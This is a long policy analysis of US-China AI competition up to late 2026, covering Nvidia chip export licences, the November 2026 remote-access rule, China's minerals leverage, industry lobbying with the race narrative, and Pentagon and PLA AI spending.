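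The H200 is several times more powerful, but Beijing restricted it too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Washington had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. The first H200 deliveries that Beijing allowed, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

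By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reports cited by Financial Express. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips to China but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's CSET, told TechCrunch that China had already been refusing most deliveries.

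These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000–30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some of the Hong Kong chips as sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the Reuters figure may be too high. In any case, far fewer chips are working in mainland China than Washington approved.

Beijing's refusal weakens the dependence theory in practice, because Washington can't make China rely on chips its government rejects. It also suggests that Chinese leaders took the risk of dependence seriously, as one would expect if Huang is right. But the refusal fits ordinary industrial policy too, and so do Beijing's rules on domestic chips.

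Beijing was less strict about American chips used abroad. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore while Huawei kept its customers in China. This probably explains why the Chinese government showed little interest in the H200 but threatened retaliation over the November 2026 rule, which affected those rentals.

### Closing the rental route

The rentals grew because of a gap in the rules. In 2023 BIS banned exports of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies in other countries, but did not clearly ban foreign data centres from renting computing power to them. The Diffusion Rule would have limited the data centres' supply of chips, but Trump's officials withdrew it without replacing it. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such remote access supplied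 24% of China's AI computing power.

Some Chinese companies may also have obtained chips more directly, by buying high-end Nvidia processors through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after the withdrawal (Quartz, 2026). BIS responded on 31 May 2026 with guidance that these subsidiaries had needed licences all along (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The guidance let existing data centres keep using their chips for the time being, which limited the damage to their owners.

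The November rule goes much further. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equivalent to only about 760 H100s. Data centres already renting out this much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

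BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from evading existing restrictions through data centres in other countries. Unusually, BIS also said in its announcement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of how divided the government was.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained a few days earlier about delays at Lutnick's Commerce Department, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Asked about the split the day after the release, Trump said that nobody would want to insult China just before visiting it. The rule nevertheless took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen.

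Domestic politics explains the rule's timing better than trade bargaining does, because a government using the rule as a bargaining tool would more likely have held it until the talks. Republicans had lost both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and lawyers expected the new Congress to examine the chip controls closely (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Congress was also investigating Nvidia. Huang resigned on 12 November, although Nvidia did not link his departure to the investigation, and the company reinstated him on 23 November with Trump's help.

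Infostart's *Jensen Huang bőrdzsekije újra fénylik, de az Nvidia mozgástere egyre szűkül* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Financial Times report, links the rule to Jensen Huang's absence. His departure may have made the release easier, but officials can't have written the rule because of it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes a 132-page document, which is too long to have been drafted in three days.

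The cost to American companies is disputed. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion the following year. Nvidia executive Colette Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips. Infostart reports that by late November Nvidia had stopped delivering advanced chips to four of the five countries, possibly only until it worked out how to comply.

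If Kress is right, most of the loss falls on Asian data centres and Chinese developers, and American cloud companies can buy the chips instead. The rule would then be weaker evidence of strategic rivalry than the October 2022 controls because, although it clearly targets China, the United States would be giving up little.

The rule also lets data centres run systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that shops and social networks use, without the new licence, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement. This exemption is consistent with both security and commercial aims, because such systems have little military value and exempting them preserves some sales.

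American policy after November did not fully follow either security theory. The ban on large rentals fits the denial theory, but the continued licensing of the H200 does not. Under the dependence theory, rentals would be allowed, because Chinese developers would keep using Nvidia's technology on chips that Washington could cut off. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, once it was no longer the most advanced. This is close to the approach of staying a couple of generations ahead, which Sullivan rejected in 2022.

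Controls can apply to models as well as chips. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the most advanced closed models. In June 2026, foreign nationals reportedly lost access to two Anthropic models. If the report is accurate, the motive depends on who made the decision. A government order that made Anthropic lose customers would fit strategic rivalry, but the company could have acted alone to prevent misuse, avoid legal trouble or stop competitors from copying its models.

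### Rare earths as leverage

China's best response to American chip controls is its hold over minerals. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which chipmakers use, and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into cars, missiles and wind turbines. Shortages of these materials do damage much faster than shortages of chips. Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets, while an AI lab short of chips falls behind over months or years.

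Beijing has repeatedly used this leverage just after an American measure. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. It put licence requirements on seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump's tariffs, and added more controls in October, after the affiliates rule. The November 2025 truce suspended the December 2024 ban and the October controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Licensing requirements for the minerals remained, as did the ban on supplying the US military.

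The minerals help explain why Washington loosened its controls in 2025, but not why it chose Nvidia's chips as the concession. They also give Beijing a reason for restraint, because it can threaten to withhold minerals only while it still supplies them.

In November 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry called the new chip rule a breach of the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. A week later it extended its suspension of the gallium ban by two months, to 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027, and that Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. The deadline for data centres to get licences falls in mid-February, three weeks after the suspension ends.

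## Who promoted the race narrative, and did it change policy?

American technology companies have warned Washington about losing to China since at least 2018, usually while seeking something from the government. They often got it when officials already agreed with them, but the warning helped much less against determined opponents. In July 2025, for example, the Senate voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws that its supporters had called necessary to beat China.

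### Companies, contractors and think tanks

The most detailed study of who spread the narrative is *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim. Liu summarised it in Transformer, which Hashim edits. The study draws largely on public material such as newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and runs from 2017, the year of China's first national AI plan, to the election spending of 2025.

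The race narrative has been traced to groups that wanted different things. Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz mostly wanted lighter regulation. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on it. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". A third group, which included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the think tanks RAND and CSET, wanted to keep advanced chips from China. Some of its members believed that whichever country reached AGI first would gain an irreversible lead.

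Two of the four authors have a financial connection to this third group. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. It has funded CSET, RAND and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. Liu discloses these connections and names the grantees, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. The foundation has long supported work on AI safety, and Liu's article is most critical of the companies that fought safety rules.

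The study also lacks a comparison group, which disclosure cannot fix. It includes only cases in which companies mentioned China, not similar requests in which nobody did. Companies that oppose regulation often succeed without a foreign threat to cite.

### Four campaigns

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg, who had been courting the Chinese government two years earlier, wanted senators to leave Facebook room to develop new products. He accepted that facial recognition might need special consent, but warned that if American companies couldn't innovate in that area, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that his notes also included a response to any proposal to break up Facebook, which described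 American technology companies as a "key asset for America" and said a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones.

Congress neither broke up Facebook nor passed a general privacy law. But the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019, and in 2020, still under Trump, it sued to separate Facebook from Instagram and WhatsApp. Facebook, now Meta, won that case in November 2025, partly because the judge found that it competed with TikTok. Chinese competition therefore helped the company as evidence about its market share rather than as a threat to the nation.

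The second campaign concerned SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, paid for a website urging Californians to contact their assembly members and warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. His veto message didn't mention China. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

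OpenAI made a much broader request in March 2025, when it answered the government's call for comments on the coming AI Action Plan. It wanted the federal government to override state AI laws and work with companies through voluntary partnerships. It also asked for looser copyright limits on training data, more data centres and more government use of AI. These measures would help OpenAI even if China had no AI industry, but the company justified them by pointing to a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". By Transformer's count, its submission mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal.

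The Action Plan of July 2025 gave OpenAI part of what it had asked for. It promised faster permits and more government use of AI, and it discouraged state regulation by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. It could not override state laws, which takes an act of Congress, and it made no change to copyright. But Trump had already repealed Biden's AI order and made "dominance" the national goal in January, two months before OpenAI wrote. Google's submission quoted the phrase from Trump's order and welcomed it. The companies were partly repeating the government's language, so it is hard to tell who was persuading whom.

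The fourth campaign used elections. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a *super PAC* (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one for state candidates elsewhere. Meta also funds the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. The project's chief executive argued that a "patchwork" of state laws would let China surge ahead.

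These groups mainly wanted one light national law to replace many state laws, and they had not got it by the autumn of 2026. In mid-September Congress was stalled on AI, and some House Democrats wanted to delay the recess until members passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Republicans lost both chambers in November, but this was not simply a defeat for Leading the Future, which backs candidates from both parties. Its effect on individual races is hard to judge because committees like it often support candidates who would have won anyway.

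### The vote on state AI laws

The fight over *pre-emption*, the overriding of state law by federal law, is the best test of the China argument in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI arms race to China. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who championed the idea in the Senate, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

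The Senate removed the ban on 1 July. Governors and attorneys general from both parties had objected to it. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted states to be able to protect children and musicians, had abandoned a compromise with Cruz the day before, and Cruz himself voted to remove the ban.

The senators still believed in the race. At a hearing that May, Cruz said America had to beat China, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Nearly every senator could agree with that goal and still reject the policy, because agreeing on the goal doesn't settle which rules would slow American companies enough to matter.

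The president was more receptive to the argument. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws he considered onerous. His order described a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI, but it could not repeal any state law. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*) describes the result as a federal government that resisted what the states were doing and passed responsibility to Congress.

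### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the chief executives he had invited were already flying to Washington. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press).

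Anthropic's Mythos model had shown an unusual ability to find security flaws in software, which worried banks and officials. The draft order was mild. It would have let developers volunteer their most capable models for government checks before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that it explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites a New York Times report that companies would have handed over their models 14 to 90 days before release.

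David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, phoned the president that morning. He reportedly said that a voluntary system could turn into a licensing regime, slow American developers and give China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk also spoke to Trump within a day of the ceremony, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). PYMNTS reports that Musk publicly denied pushing for the order to be shelved. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for shelving the order was that Trump "just hates regulation".

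The industry and Trump's own side were both divided. OpenAI and Anthropic favoured the voluntary checks, according to Fortune (2026), although both companies had repeatedly warned the government about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, while a few days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's allies had asked for compulsory testing.

The White House released a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days later. It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The opponents therefore won a short delay and, if the reports about the draft are right, a maximum review period a third as long. That is a real concession, but the order still provides for government assessment before release.

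### Did the argument cause the policies?

Invoking China has had mixed success in changing policy, as the table shows, although Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

| Request backed by the China argument | What happened | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Facebook whole and lightly regulated, 2018 | No break-up or general privacy law; a $5 billion fine | Congress had failed for years to agree on privacy |
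| Stop SB 1047, 2024 | A veto, then a milder law | Newsom's doubts about the bill; the industry's importance to California |
| OpenAI's proposals, 2025 | Several adopted; none on copyright | Officials already wanted fewer rules and faster building |
| A ten-year ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Rejected 99–1 | Senators cared more about states' powers and child safety |
| A light national law, 2025–26 | None by September 2026 | Party conflict; public worry about AI |
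| Cancel the order on model checks, 2026 | Twelve days' delay and a shorter review | Trump's dislike of regulation |

The 2026 order is the best evidence that the race argument can change a decision, because the text was finished and the guests were on their way when Sacks called. But he raised fears of licensing as well as of China, and the president needed little convincing. The other policies took months and involved many people, so the effect of any one argument is much harder to isolate.

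The dispute over chips is more revealing because companies cited competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Amodei wants strict export controls and says China could overtake America economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The government largely followed Amodei's view under Biden and Nvidia's in 2025, then tightened the controls again in November 2026. Both sides cited the race throughout, so it cannot explain why the policy changed, and a change of president and a lost election explain it better.

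Commercial interests had also shifted. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that American technology leaders had reached the limits of what they could earn behind the controls and were looking for markets abroad. Rendall and colleagues see the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not raced consistently. The government would have had trouble approving that sale if it had simply been following the race narrative.

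The same split appears in election spending. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards and chip controls, and so opposes much of Leading the Future's agenda. Candidates funded by either side could promise to beat China.

Speakers who cite China to argue for light regulation also disagree about what kind of rival it is. They usually complain that Chinese companies will get ahead because nobody restrains them, but Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's approach because it involves too much state control.

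Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, including the one where Gupta spoke. She found that senators took up industry witnesses' claims, including the idea that American companies' work on AI promotes the country's values and interests. She counts ten of 16 participants as industry representatives, though she also gives a total of 21 witnesses. She labels two academics, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly industry, which fits Bengio poorly because he has called for a pause in building more powerful systems. Her study shows that the hearings gave companies a prominent platform and that their language spread, but it can't show that the language changed policy, since the hearings produced no major law.

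In these cases, the race narrative seems to have been most useful to people who had already made up their minds.

### Did the promoters believe it?

Liu accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns", but her account of Leopold Aschenbrenner shows how hard it is to separate belief from interest. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that "the free world's very survival" depended on beating China to advanced AI, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and power. He then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and is now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion. These investments suggest that he believes his prediction, but they also give him a financial reason to keep persuading other people.

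According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". That is one person's judgement, and Altman may have repeated something he had heard and believed.

Giving up revenue is better evidence of sincerity than making a speech. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, though no rule required it to. One of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic may also have expected to benefit by making its models harder to copy and by pleasing officials in Washington.

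### Did officials need persuading?

Companies had little to do with national security officials' reasons for fearing Chinese AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed academic and policy writing and found that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the "cold war" framing, because they see AI's mix of civilian and military uses as vital to national security. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), an Oxford thesis, argues that when a state can't easily tell whether a rival's technology is for civilian or military use, it has reason to prepare for the worst, and the rival then has reason to do the same. This can happen without anyone lobbying either government.

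Kot's account explains why the two governments would be suspicious of each other, but not quick reversals such as Washington's on the H20 chip in 2025. Lobbying and trade talks are more plausible causes of those.

The officials also had ties to the advocates. Liu cites a WIRED report that traces much of the work on the October 2022 chip controls to a few people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and then served on the National Security Commission on AI. These people moved between think tanks and government with money from a foundation. They promoted the race narrative, but they did not speak for the industry, since the policy they wanted cost American chipmakers sales.

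### A self-serving argument can be true

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and the risks are real but thinks Washington has based its strategy on an incomplete account of them. An interested party's argument is best checked piece by piece, as Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, does for deregulation. He calls the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". His article's title plays on mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed itself.

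Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the race matters, and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He says three things would have to be true:

1. The lead that a country gains by moving faster has to last.
2. Safety rules have to slow companies down by a significant amount.
3. The extra speed has to make the country safer, after counting the harm that the missing rules would have prevented.

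On the first point, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese models that fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. Gaps in test scores can mislead, but the lead is only six to eight months, too short to call durable.

His evidence on the second comes largely from environmental regulation, where researchers have generally found small effects on competitiveness. AI might be different, since a new model can be out of date within months. He also thinks clear rules help companies by reducing uncertainty.

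His third point is stronger now than when he wrote it. He expected deregulation to lead first to cyberattacks and mass disinformation, then to easier access to biological weapons, and eventually to systems that people could not control. Within a year, an administration that disliked regulation was designing checks on new models because of their cyber abilities.

Beijing has loosened some regulation but has not given it up to win the AI race. Its 2023 rules on generative AI kept security assessments, algorithm registration and content controls, but dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement. Abiri sees this as a milder form of the same sacrifice of regulation. An American company that says it is competing against unregulated rivals is therefore mostly wrong, although China's government has adjusted its rules to help its own industry.

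The May 2026 order is a specific case in which the claim can be checked. Its 90-day review would have delayed a model's public release while the developer carried on training the next one. Chinese labs also learn from American models by distillation, which they can do only once they can use them. The US lead is only six to eight months, and Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, agree that the review would have been a real drawback. But the delay might have reduced the developer's sales without much reducing the US lead.

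## How much of the competition is military?

Military spending is a small part of the competition. The four largest American builders of data centres plan to spend more than six times what the Pentagon has requested for AI and autonomous systems, and the Chinese military's published AI contracts are tiny compared with what Chinese technology companies invest. But spending doesn't reliably show how much military power matters to the two governments, because their armed forces can use chips and models that companies built for civilian customers.

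### Why armed forces want AI

Intelligence services collect far more than their analysts can review. A model can translate intercepted messages or pick out ships in satellite images, and people can then check the results. A model that writes good software can also find flaws in other people's software, which helps both cyber attackers and defenders. Military planners use decision-support systems, which combine reports from many sensors and suggest targets or courses of action. The best-known American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System.

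The case for strategic rivalry is that a state that falls behind militarily may not get a chance to catch up, whereas a company that falls behind loses customers. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop every incoming missile. Either would weaken the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such systems, even ones designed by a superintelligence. A defence ministry that thought he was probably right would still spend a lot in case he was wrong.

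Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments can therefore reach different conclusions about who is ahead, and both can enter a crisis expecting to win.

Each military measures itself against the other. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) lists deterring China second among four main aims, after defending the homeland, in its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). It wants a defence strong enough to deny China control of the "First Island Chain", which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Chinese leaders want their armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to match and eventually surpass American capabilities, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Xi Jinping has told the PLA to speed up "intelligentization",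 its word for bringing AI and related technologies into warfare.

### What the Pentagon has asked for

The Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked for $58.5 billion for AI and for a network linking the sensors, commanders and weapons of all the services, plus another $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. These categories are broader than the earlier one, so the request for AI grew less than the figures suggest.

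The largest item is $46 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of computing infrastructure. The government would own the data centres, clear them for highly classified work and use them to replace the Pentagon's scattered clusters of chips, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The remaining $12.5 billion for AI includes $6.8 billion to fit AI into existing systems and $2.3 billion for Maven and a related targeting network.

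Congress may never approve much of this money. About $85 billion of the $112.5 billion total depends on a separate budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Republicans lost both chambers in November, so the bill has poor prospects unless it passes before the new members take their seats in January 2027. The size of the AI Arsenal is also unclear. DefenseScoop gives $29.5 billion, while Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a single purchasing line of $4.2 billion. The smaller figure probably covers only part of the programme.

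The United States would probably want many of the drones in the request, and defences against other people's drones, even if it expected no conflict with China. When a general explained the planned spending on drones to reporters, his example was the war in Ukraine. Funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion in one year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026).

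The four big hyperscalers plan about $730 billion in capital spending for 2026, about 6.5 times the Pentagon's entire request for AI and autonomy. Excluding the part of the request that depends on a separate bill, the ratio is about 27 to one. Both ratios are rough, because the request includes the drones themselves and some money for later years, and the companies' spending covers more than AI.

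### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies are much smaller than its budget for infrastructure. The four contracts awarded in July 2025 were worth at most a combined $800 million, about a thousandth of the hyperscalers' planned capital spending for 2026.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. He also threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for companies that could expose the armed forces to sabotage by an adversary. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon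 six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. Anthropic sued in March.

Officials' threat to compel Anthropic suggests that they considered its model valuable for war, and the armed forces were already using it to plan strikes on Iran. But a government preoccupied with beating China would probably keep such a supplier if it could. The Decoder reports that researchers at CSET say conflicts with companies like Anthropic are among the factors weakening America's position. Officials may have thought that control over the terms was worth losing Anthropic, or that OpenAI's models would do just as well. Anthropic also risked a contract and its other government business over limits unrelated to China.

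### Military-civil fusion and what the PLA buys

Chinese leaders have tried to connect the military and civilian economies since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence policy. Military-civil fusion aims to give the PLA access to civilian technology and to let private companies and universities compete for contracts that once went to a few state conglomerates. Beijing now uses the term less often in public, but McFaul and colleagues think the policy's goals have not changed.

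Their study is the most detailed public test of how far the policy has worked. They collected 2,857 notices of AI-related PLA contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024, and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of these were founded after 2010. State firms and defence-linked research institutions still took 11 of the top 15 places. An earlier CSET study also found that most suppliers were private firms founded after 2010. Its sample was much smaller, with 343 notices from April to November 2020, according to CSET's *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

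One of the private companies, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA's Rocket Force a drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Civilian universities also won military contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua University. One of Tsinghua's was for software that generates virtual targets for drones. McFaul and colleagues cannot show that military-civil fusion caused any of this, because China's private technology sector was growing quickly anyway.

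The PLA's requests for proposals are more revealing than its list of suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 of these requests from the same two years. The PLA repeatedly sought help detecting American ships and submarines and countering American satellites. Other requests covered deepfakes, cyber defence and a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. The PLA seems especially interested in decision-support systems because it doubts its officers' judgement.

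Most of the PLA's requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so it was probably running trials. Probasco and colleagues do not know which systems worked or entered service. They also withheld references to individual documents, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation. Their definition of AI is broad enough to include some drones and data-storage projects.

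The PLA's published spending is small compared with commercial investment. The 2,090 award notices that stated a value totalled $535.5 million over two years, or about $270 million a year. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance together invest roughly $54 billion a year, about 200 times as much. The true ratio must be lower because 767 notices gave no value and secret contracts do not appear, but it is impossible to say by how much.

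### Civilian technology with military uses

Military spending understates the role of rivalry if armed forces can get most of what they need from civilian industry. McFaul and Bresnick argue in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) does this. China's best models, as far as they know, come from commercial labs, and the PLA adopts them. In August 2025, one unit requested a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents and analyse flight paths. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek building a military product, because anyone can download them.

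The documented scale of this is modest. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from six months of 2025 for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that year referring to DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen, but could not verify everything Jamestown had seen, according to Taipei Times (2025).

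The PLA also buys American chips, though the known quantities are small. McFaul and Bresnick found a May 2025 request from a military laboratory for 16 of Nvidia's H100s. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Washington research group C4ADS, counts at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, and reports that the buyers obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) draws on more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 name specific chips, and the largest contract was for a $55 million cluster at the National University of Defense Technology. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it benefits from alarm about them, but it also acknowledges that American controls caused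 failed tenders and shortages.

These numbers weaken the argument that chip controls keep chips out of the PLA's hands, because an army that needs dozens or hundreds at a time can usually find a reseller, however strict the limits on bulk sales. The better security argument, which McFaul and Bresnick also make, is that fewer chips would slow China's commercial labs and so leave the PLA with weaker models to adopt. Jensen Huang replies that the PLA doesn't need American technology and would never rely on it. He is at best partly right, since many PLA notices require domestic hardware but others name Nvidia chips.

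Officials who accept the indirect argument can treat ordinary business as military aid. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia's technical help had improved DeepSeek models that the Chinese military later used (Nellis, 2026, *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*). Companies routinely give large customers software support, and that support could have led to military use without either company intending it.

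Because civilian AI also has military uses, a small military budget is weak evidence against rivalry, though it isn't evidence for rivalry either. Steel, shipping and universities also serve armies, and if every civilian industry useful to them counted as military, no investment could count as commercial. A government building up civilian AI for military reasons would probably accept losses to hold back its rival's civilian industry. The October 2022 chip controls fit that description, but the later H200 licences do not.

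A lead in civilian models adds to military strength only if soldiers use them well. Probasco and colleagues warn that having the best commercial models does not mean the American armed forces will deploy AI better than the PLA. Slow military purchasing could waste an American lead of six to eight months.

### What hacking skills changed in 2026

The cyber abilities of frontier models made the overlap between civilian and military technology hard for officials to ignore. Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to find security flaws, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. The improvements that made the model more useful to programmers therefore also made it more useful to attackers. Anthropic initially gave access only to selected organisations, and OpenAI also reserved some cyber functions for vetted users.

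The government's position also changed in June 2026, when Trump ordered voluntary checks on new models. American and British testers examined the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, so two governments treated it as a security matter.

Most of these measures would make sense even without rivalry with China, since criminals can use the same tools. Rules based on nationality would point more specifically to rivalry if the government imposed them. Foreigners reportedly lost access to two Anthropic models, but it is unclear whether the government required this.

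### Signs of a military purpose

Some choices are hard to explain by commercial motives because they raise costs or turn away customers. The table lists those that would best distinguish a military programme from a civilian industry whose products soldiers also use.

| Sign | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Classified computing built for the state | Up to $46 billion requested; funding uncertain | Some clusters at military institutions; secret ones unknown |
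| State takeover of a leading lab | None | None known; the state funds separate AGI institutes |
| Controls on staff | Security clearances for classified work; no known general limits | Reported limits on foreign travel by some AI staff |
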